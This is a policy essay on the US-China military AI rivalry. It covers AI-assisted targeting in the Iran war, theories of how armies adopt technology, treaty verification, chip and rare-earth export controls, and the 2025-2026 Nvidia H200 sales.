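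Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that former officials blamed people and old data, while a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

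All of these accounts could be true, because a person can approve a target that software has recommended from a faulty database. Outdated data can also cause such a disaster without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence databases still listed its old address, and an officer's doubts about the target did not stop the attack.

AI may have changed how many errors could pass through in one day. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift. The US military could have found 125 people, so the lack of checking was a choice about staff and time as well as a problem with software. Palantir has since built tools to search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, which suggests that AI could also have helped prevent the strike.

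#### Targets struck and aims achieved

The number of targets struck does not measure what American forces achieved. Attacks on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, yet two weeks later the US intelligence agencies were still discussing what Iran would do "if the current government remains in power and is able to rebuild". ODNI also reported that Iraqi militias had answered Iran's call to attack US bases and caused some damage, and that hackers linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

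That assessment used information up to 14 March, so it cannot show how the war turned out, but it does show that more than 1,000 strikes in a day had not quickly ended Iran's ability to respond. Independent scrutiny has concentrated on the conduct of the war. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but that finding does not address whether Maven brought the United States closer to its aims. To measure Maven's effect, an analyst would need to know which targets planners would have missed or struck later without it, and how much those targets mattered to Iran.

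The war with Iran is also a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China. American forces had far better aircraft and missiles and would probably have dominated the air war even without AI. A rival with similar weapons could jam communications, plant false information or attack the data centres.

### How quickly armies absorb a general technology

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that AI will change armies slowly because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The paper defines such technologies by their room for continual improvement, their many uses across the economy, and their dependence on changes in related technologies. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came after they rearranged their machines and gave each one its own motor.

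They derive several predictions about war from this. A general-purpose technology improves many military tasks, including routine ones such as supply, so its total effect is hard to foresee. It also makes the country's factories more productive, which helps them produce weapons. Both effects take decades. Armies that can draw on a broad civilian industry with plenty of trained engineers gain the most.

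Their main evidence is the history of electricity. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but armies and navies were still adopting electrical equipment during and after the First World War. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers disliked taking orders from shore. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and captured about 100,000 men.

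Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia's armed forces were simply bad at adopting new technology by looking at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills than electrical communications. They found that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in communications. This supports their theory, but it is one comparison between two countries. Russian generals at Tannenberg also coordinated their armies badly, and better telephones might not have fixed that.

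If AI follows electricity's timetable, the slow period that began with the breakthroughs of the early 2010s could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that new technologies may now spread faster, and that AI differs from electricity in other ways, such as its ability to act autonomously.

#### The case for faster change

Other scholars expect AI to spread quickly. Daniel Drezner argues that general-purpose technologies spread rapidly from leading countries to lagging ones because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Michael Horowitz suggests that if military algorithms resemble commercial ones, AI could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other armies. Ding and Dafoe point out that this is only one possibility he considers. Horowitz also notes that the most important military uses may come from secret military research,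 and that computing costs could keep poorer countries out.

Since Ding and Dafoe wrote, the war in Ukraine has provided evidence for the view that change is faster. The US intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that both sides were devising new drone measures and countermeasures within weeks. Ukraine had no space infrastructure of its own, but used commercial and foreign satellite services against Russia, which had decades of experience in space. The agencies expect drones, commercial images and AI to make real-time targeting available to many armed forces.

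These examples show that an army at war can adopt a particular tool very quickly, but not that AI has transformed the army's training, maintenance, logistics and command, which is what Ding and Dafoe mean by a general transformation. That distinction makes their theory harder to refute, because they can treat any fast success as a single application. A fair test would cover many ordinary tasks across an army. If most had changed substantially by the mid-2030s, the timetable based on electricity would be wrong.

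If Drezner is right, a rival could soon turn commercial AI into military power, and a small technical lead would not last. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a chip sold today will probably do little for the PLA in the next few years, but China's large civilian AI industry could matter a great deal later. They also think a wide supply of engineers matters more than a few star researchers or the most advanced technology. On that view, how many months Chinese models trail American ones is a poor measure of military danger.

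#### Cheap weapons in large numbers

The 2026 assessment gives another reason to doubt that the most advanced technology will decide a war. The intelligence agencies wrote that armies cannot keep replacing expensive, slow-to-build weapons in a long, intense conflict, and that some combatants had mass-produced cheap, low-tech ones whose "sheer numbers" made up for their lack of sophistication. They concluded that future wars would require balancing quality and quantity.

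The agencies also judged that China, Russia and several other countries would "almost certainly" plan to combine advanced missiles with cheaper, expendable systems to strain American defences. For that purpose, a country's capacity to make motors, batteries and simple chips could matter more than its best AI model. Even so, a modest AI program can help a cheap drone reach its target when an enemy jams the pilot's signal.

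### What is known about the PLA's AI

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody has seen its AI tested in one. Outsiders have to judge it from purchases, exercises and displays. For example, the Department of War judged that AI features on weapons shown at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, China's largest arms fair, were modest or aspirational. This judgement is more credible because the department has reasons to stress China's strength.

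Displays at the Zhuhai air show indicate that China's arms makers consider AI worth advertising, but they are weak evidence of what a PLA brigade could do with it while under attack. Manufacturers want to impress foreign buyers and their own government, so they may call simple automation "intelligent". The PLA may also keep its best systems out of sight.

According to the Department of War, the PLA has tried to apply lessons from the war in Ukraine about autonomous systems, satellite communications and urban fighting to its training and force structure. This is evidence that the PLA is trying to absorb new technology, and it is consistent with its many requests for AI products. It is harder to tell whether the effort has succeeded. In May 2025 Pakistan flew Chinese-made J-10C fighters against India, which gave outsiders some evidence about Chinese aircraft and missiles but very little about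 the PLA's people or its AI.

The department's warning that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 does not depend on AI either. The main options it describes are an amphibious invasion, a campaign of strikes and possibly a blockade, and the PLA could attempt all of these without advanced AI. Better AI might help it find ships or coordinate drones, but the PLA would still have to move troops across roughly 100 miles of water and supply them. China's commanders have no combat experience with these systems, which could make them cautious or lead them to trust software that has worked only in exercises.

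## How the framing changes policy and the rival's behaviour

American officials have to act on what the PLA's AI might become, and Chinese officials then respond to what the Americans do. Each government calls its own measures defensive. Since the US chip controls began, China has restricted mineral exports and discouraged its companies from buying American chips.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose a country buys tanks only to guard its border. Its neighbour cannot know what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up poorer and closer to a war that neither wanted. But if the first country does plan to invade, the neighbour is right to arm, and it has to decide before it knows the first country's intentions.

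Dual-use technology makes intentions even harder to read. A tank is plainly military, but a government looking at a foreign data centre has to guess whether the army uses it. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), argues that the government may fear the worst, treat the technology as a weapon, and respond by promoting its own industry or cutting off the rival's supplies. Those steps are ambiguous too, because the government that imposes an export control sees it as protection, while the one whose companies lose their suppliers sees it as sabotage.

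### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

Rivals can sometimes escape the dilemma by agreeing on limits and checking that both sides keep to them. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two properties of a technology affect their chances. Distinguishability depends on how different the military and civilian versions look, how differently they are made and deployed, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. Integration is the range of uses a technology has in the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs closer monitoring. High integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many other things.

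| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Monitoring from outside, or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Intrusive inspections, which states can accept (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with almost no workable treaty (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they grew more distinct from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

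Space weapons became harder to limit. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle included in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Americans struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

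Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of their 29 historical cases strongly support the theory. At least one of those grades looks generous, because they count the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support but record no attempt to agree on one. They do record such attempts for cyber weapons and drones. War on the Rocks also cautions that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed partly because of ordinary politics, such as disputes over export controls.

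Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. To find out whether a data centre was training a targeting program, an inspector would need access to its code, and would probably see trade secrets and unrelated military work. They are extrapolating, since AI is not among their cases and they excluded microprocessors because a component is not a weapon. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they own, but a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

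### From checking users to restricting a country

A government that cannot get a verifiable treaty can still act alone, and the United States has done so mainly through export controls. Kot argues that how strict these controls are depends on the country as well as the technology. Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips without alarming Washington as China does. A country's civilian technology looks threatening when the state can tell private companies what to do and when its civilian and military industries are closely connected.

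Kot traces these concerns through US policy. Until 1971, the United States kept a sweeping trade embargo on China because officials assumed any trade would help its military. In the 1980s, the United States wanted a stronger China to counter the Soviet Union, so it supplied the country with equipment for making artillery shells, torpedoes and radar. It did not need to separate civilian buyers from military ones because it was helping both.

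The distinction became important after Chinese troops crushed the 1989 protests in Beijing and the Soviet Union collapsed. Washington no longer wanted to help the PLA, but American companies wanted Chinese customers, and European competitors would have taken any sales the Americans gave up. Officials therefore relied on end-use and end-user controls, such as the separate supercomputer limits for civilian and military buyers. A 2007 rule confirmed that officials would generally approve civilian sales and refuse those that made a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military. In 2020, by one estimate, the United States sold China $22.6 billion of goods subject to dual-use controls, and 97.9% of them needed no individual licence.

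This approach became harder to sustain as Xi Jinping promoted military-civil fusion and tightened the party's hold on business. US officials put hundreds more Chinese organisations on the Entity List, but a listed company can resume buying under a new name. In October 2022 they began requiring licences to export advanced chips to anyone in China. Chinese companies that had avoided military work lost access along with those that had not, which weakened their commercial reason to stay away from the PLA.

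Kot acknowledges the limits of this account. It rests on one pair of countries and leaves out how China sees the United States. It also cannot easily separate the effects of distinguishability from those of hostility, since officials who already fear China may both restrict its trade and assume that its companies serve the military. A proper test would compare two equally hostile periods, with China's companies easier to tell apart from its military in one of them, but Kot doubts that such periods exist. The rivalry may also be partly economic, since Western governments have clashed with China over electric cars, which have few direct military uses.

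Events since the thesis are rough evidence that distinguishability is not a complete explanation. Chinese companies were no easier to tell apart from the PLA in January 2026 than in 2022, yet the United States relaxed its policy on some advanced chips that month and tightened its rules on renting chips in November.

China can apply the same reasoning to the United States. Kot cites research that finds American public and private institutions even more closely intertwined in defence innovation than China's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of China racing towards superintelligence comes almost entirely from US-associated actors. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. China's 2017 goal of world-leading AI shows, though, that it was already competing in a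 broader sense.

### China's own dual-use controls

China has copied much of the American export control system. Kot describes a Chinese "Watch List" of foreign buyers who do not cooperate with checks, similar to a US list of buyers whom officials could not verify. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Many observers saw this as retaliation for new US chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China added controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics.

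The measures of 9 October 2025 went much further. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes rules that would have covered products made outside China. A listed foreign product worth $1,000 would have needed a licence from Beijing if it contained at least $1 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. The commerce ministry would normally have refused licences to military buyers. It also said it would look more closely at exports connected with advanced chips and with AI that had potential military applications, so both governments now gave military AI as a reason for restricting civilian goods.

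A ministry spokesman linked China's rare-earth export controls to a US rule announced ten days earlier, which extended the Entity List to companies mostly owned by organisations already on it. China's new rules contained a similar 50% ownership test. President Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). These three rounds of escalation in a few weeks look very much like a security dilemma.

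The events that followed look more like a trade negotiation. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side agreed to postpone its measures for a year, as Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) reports. The formal Chinese notice, described in O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025), suspended six announcements, including the rules on foreign-made products, which had not yet taken effect. Governments can trade away measures they adopted out of real fear, though less easily than those they adopted as bargaining chips. Mondaq also notes that the Chinese controls cover many commercial goods without reference to any security use.

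China has suspended the October measures until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended the December 2024 ban until 27 January. Its general licensing requirements for the minerals remain in force, as does its ban on dual-use exports to US military users.

China announced the second of these extensions on 24 November 2026, eight days after the United States restricted rented chips. Its foreign ministry had accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Beijing nevertheless left the minerals ban suspended, which shows that retaliation is not automatic. But the extension lasts only two months, so China could still retaliate early in 2027.

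### Whether controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the chip controls argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Few companies then had reason to choose a slower Chinese chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after the first US bans in 2022.

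Investors seem to agree that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the November 2026 rule came out, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9%, while those of two AI developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). These movements reflect expected profits, and a chipmaker can earn more without making better chips if its customers have nowhere else to go.

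*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) makes a more general case against the controls. It finds little current or historical evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long, and notes that Chinese manufacturers were already making an older generation of high-bandwidth memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026. But even if technology always spreads eventually, controls do not necessarily make it spread faster, and officials may be content with a delay of a few years.

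China's drive for self-reliance began well before 2022. Made in China 2025 dates from 2015, and China's share of capacity for older logic chips grew rapidly even though the main US controls targeted advanced ones. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds a similar trend in patents between 2000 and 2025. By 2025, Chinese patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science than on any other country's. The study covers innovation in general, so it is only indirect evidence about chips, but it weakens the case that US controls started the trend.

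The controls have probably increased China's effort to make advanced chips while reducing the number it has made so far. They created demand for Huawei's chips but cut off the machines and memory needed to produce them. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast assumed Chinese factories would still fall well short of demand. Whether the extra effort eventually outweighs the lost equipment will depend largely on how soon China can make its own lithography machines and memory.

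### American chips as a Chinese security risk

Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips to stop smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Still, a chip that reported its position to an American company would obviously worry a foreign government.

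The same problem arose when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China. The US government takes a 25% cut and requires the chips to pass through the United States so that it can collect the money legally. Beijing reportedly worried that the chips might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Stopping the chips for inspection therefore reassures Washington but gives Beijing a reason to distrust them. No public evidence shows that anyone tampered with the chips.

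Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also invested in Chinese alternatives. Buying Chinese chips as well would not make a hidden flaw in an H200 any less dangerous, so such a condition makes more sense as industrial policy than as protection against sabotage. It would still address a separate security concern by reducing China's dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

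China's caution kept many advanced chips out of the mainland. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Some sales followed, yet in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Huawei reportedly planned to make about that many of its best chip in all of 2026.

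### Threat language and the H200

The sales to China were also hard to reconcile with what the US government had written about the military danger. Trump announced them in December 2025, the same month the Department of War was still warning that advanced chips would almost certainly underpin the PLA's future way of war. When American officials relaxed the licensing policy in January 2026, they kept the performance limit that the H200 exceeds and published no finding that the PLA had become less interested in such chips.

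Supporters of the sales also make a security argument. According to Tom's Hardware, officials concluded that selling older chips while withholding the newest could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

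This argument is coherent, but it depends on Beijing letting companies buy enough American chips to neglect Chinese ones, which it was visibly reluctant to do. The argument does little to answer the military concern, because a tiny fraction of the approved sales could fill many of the PLA's published requests, and the government's 25% share of the sales doesn't reduce that risk.

Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company with approval to buy 75,000 H200s could not rent 758 of them abroad unless the data centre had a licence, which made the policy look stranger. The sale approval and the rental rule are compatible if officials want to decide each large deal themselves, but then they use the military threat to choose which deals to examine, not which to approve. The day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. It gave no reason, according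 to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

If officials had defined the harm they feared, as Gupta and Reddie want, they would have had to show in December 2025 that the H200 did not contribute to it. Even with such a definition, a president could accept a known risk in return for a trade deal, but that risk would be easier to see.

### Who gains from the language of threat

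Some critics argue that the threat from China serves mainly to weaken regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe any delay would let a rival win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google have also described AI as a global contest when advising the US government on policy.

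Abiri, a law professor, replies that the sacrifice would make sense only if a technical lead lasted, regulation seriously slowed progress, and speed without safeguards made a country safer. As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This evidence overstates the case, because Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023. His argument that good rules can encourage innovation also relies heavily on research into environmental regulation. He argues more convincingly that removing safeguards at home does not stop a rival from copying a dangerous model, and may make theft or misuse easier.

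Gupta and Reddie see large companies as the beneficiaries instead, because they can afford the reporting, secure buildings and outside testing that rules based on computing power require, while small laboratories often cannot. The companies that own the infrastructure also gain influence over which risks officials examine. Yet the chip controls hurt Nvidia, one of the largest incumbents. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, and he spent years lobbying to sell there. He too used the language of security, arguing that the United States would keep its advantage only if the world ran on American chips.

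Motives are also hard to establish for individual rules. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the November 2026 rule to the controversy around Huang, who had resigned the week before. The New York Times had reported that US authorities believed Chinese intelligence had recruited a businesswoman with whom Huang had an affair. China rejects the report. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but the demand for a rule was older, since the House had passed a bill against the same kind of rental in January.

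Kot reviewed the claim that technology entrepreneurs drive the AI rivalry for profit, found the evidence anecdotal, and knew of no systematic test. Even proof of a profit motive would not settle whether the threat is real, because a company can profit from a threat that exists. The PLA's requests for Nvidia chips, for example, are real even if they help an American company's lobbyists.

Analysts can better judge a policy by checking whether its details address the danger that officials cite. Screening a chip buyer's customers addresses the fear that chips will be diverted to the PLA, but taking a quarter of the sales revenue does not. A moratorium on state AI laws also fails this test unless its supporters can show which of those laws would slow military work.
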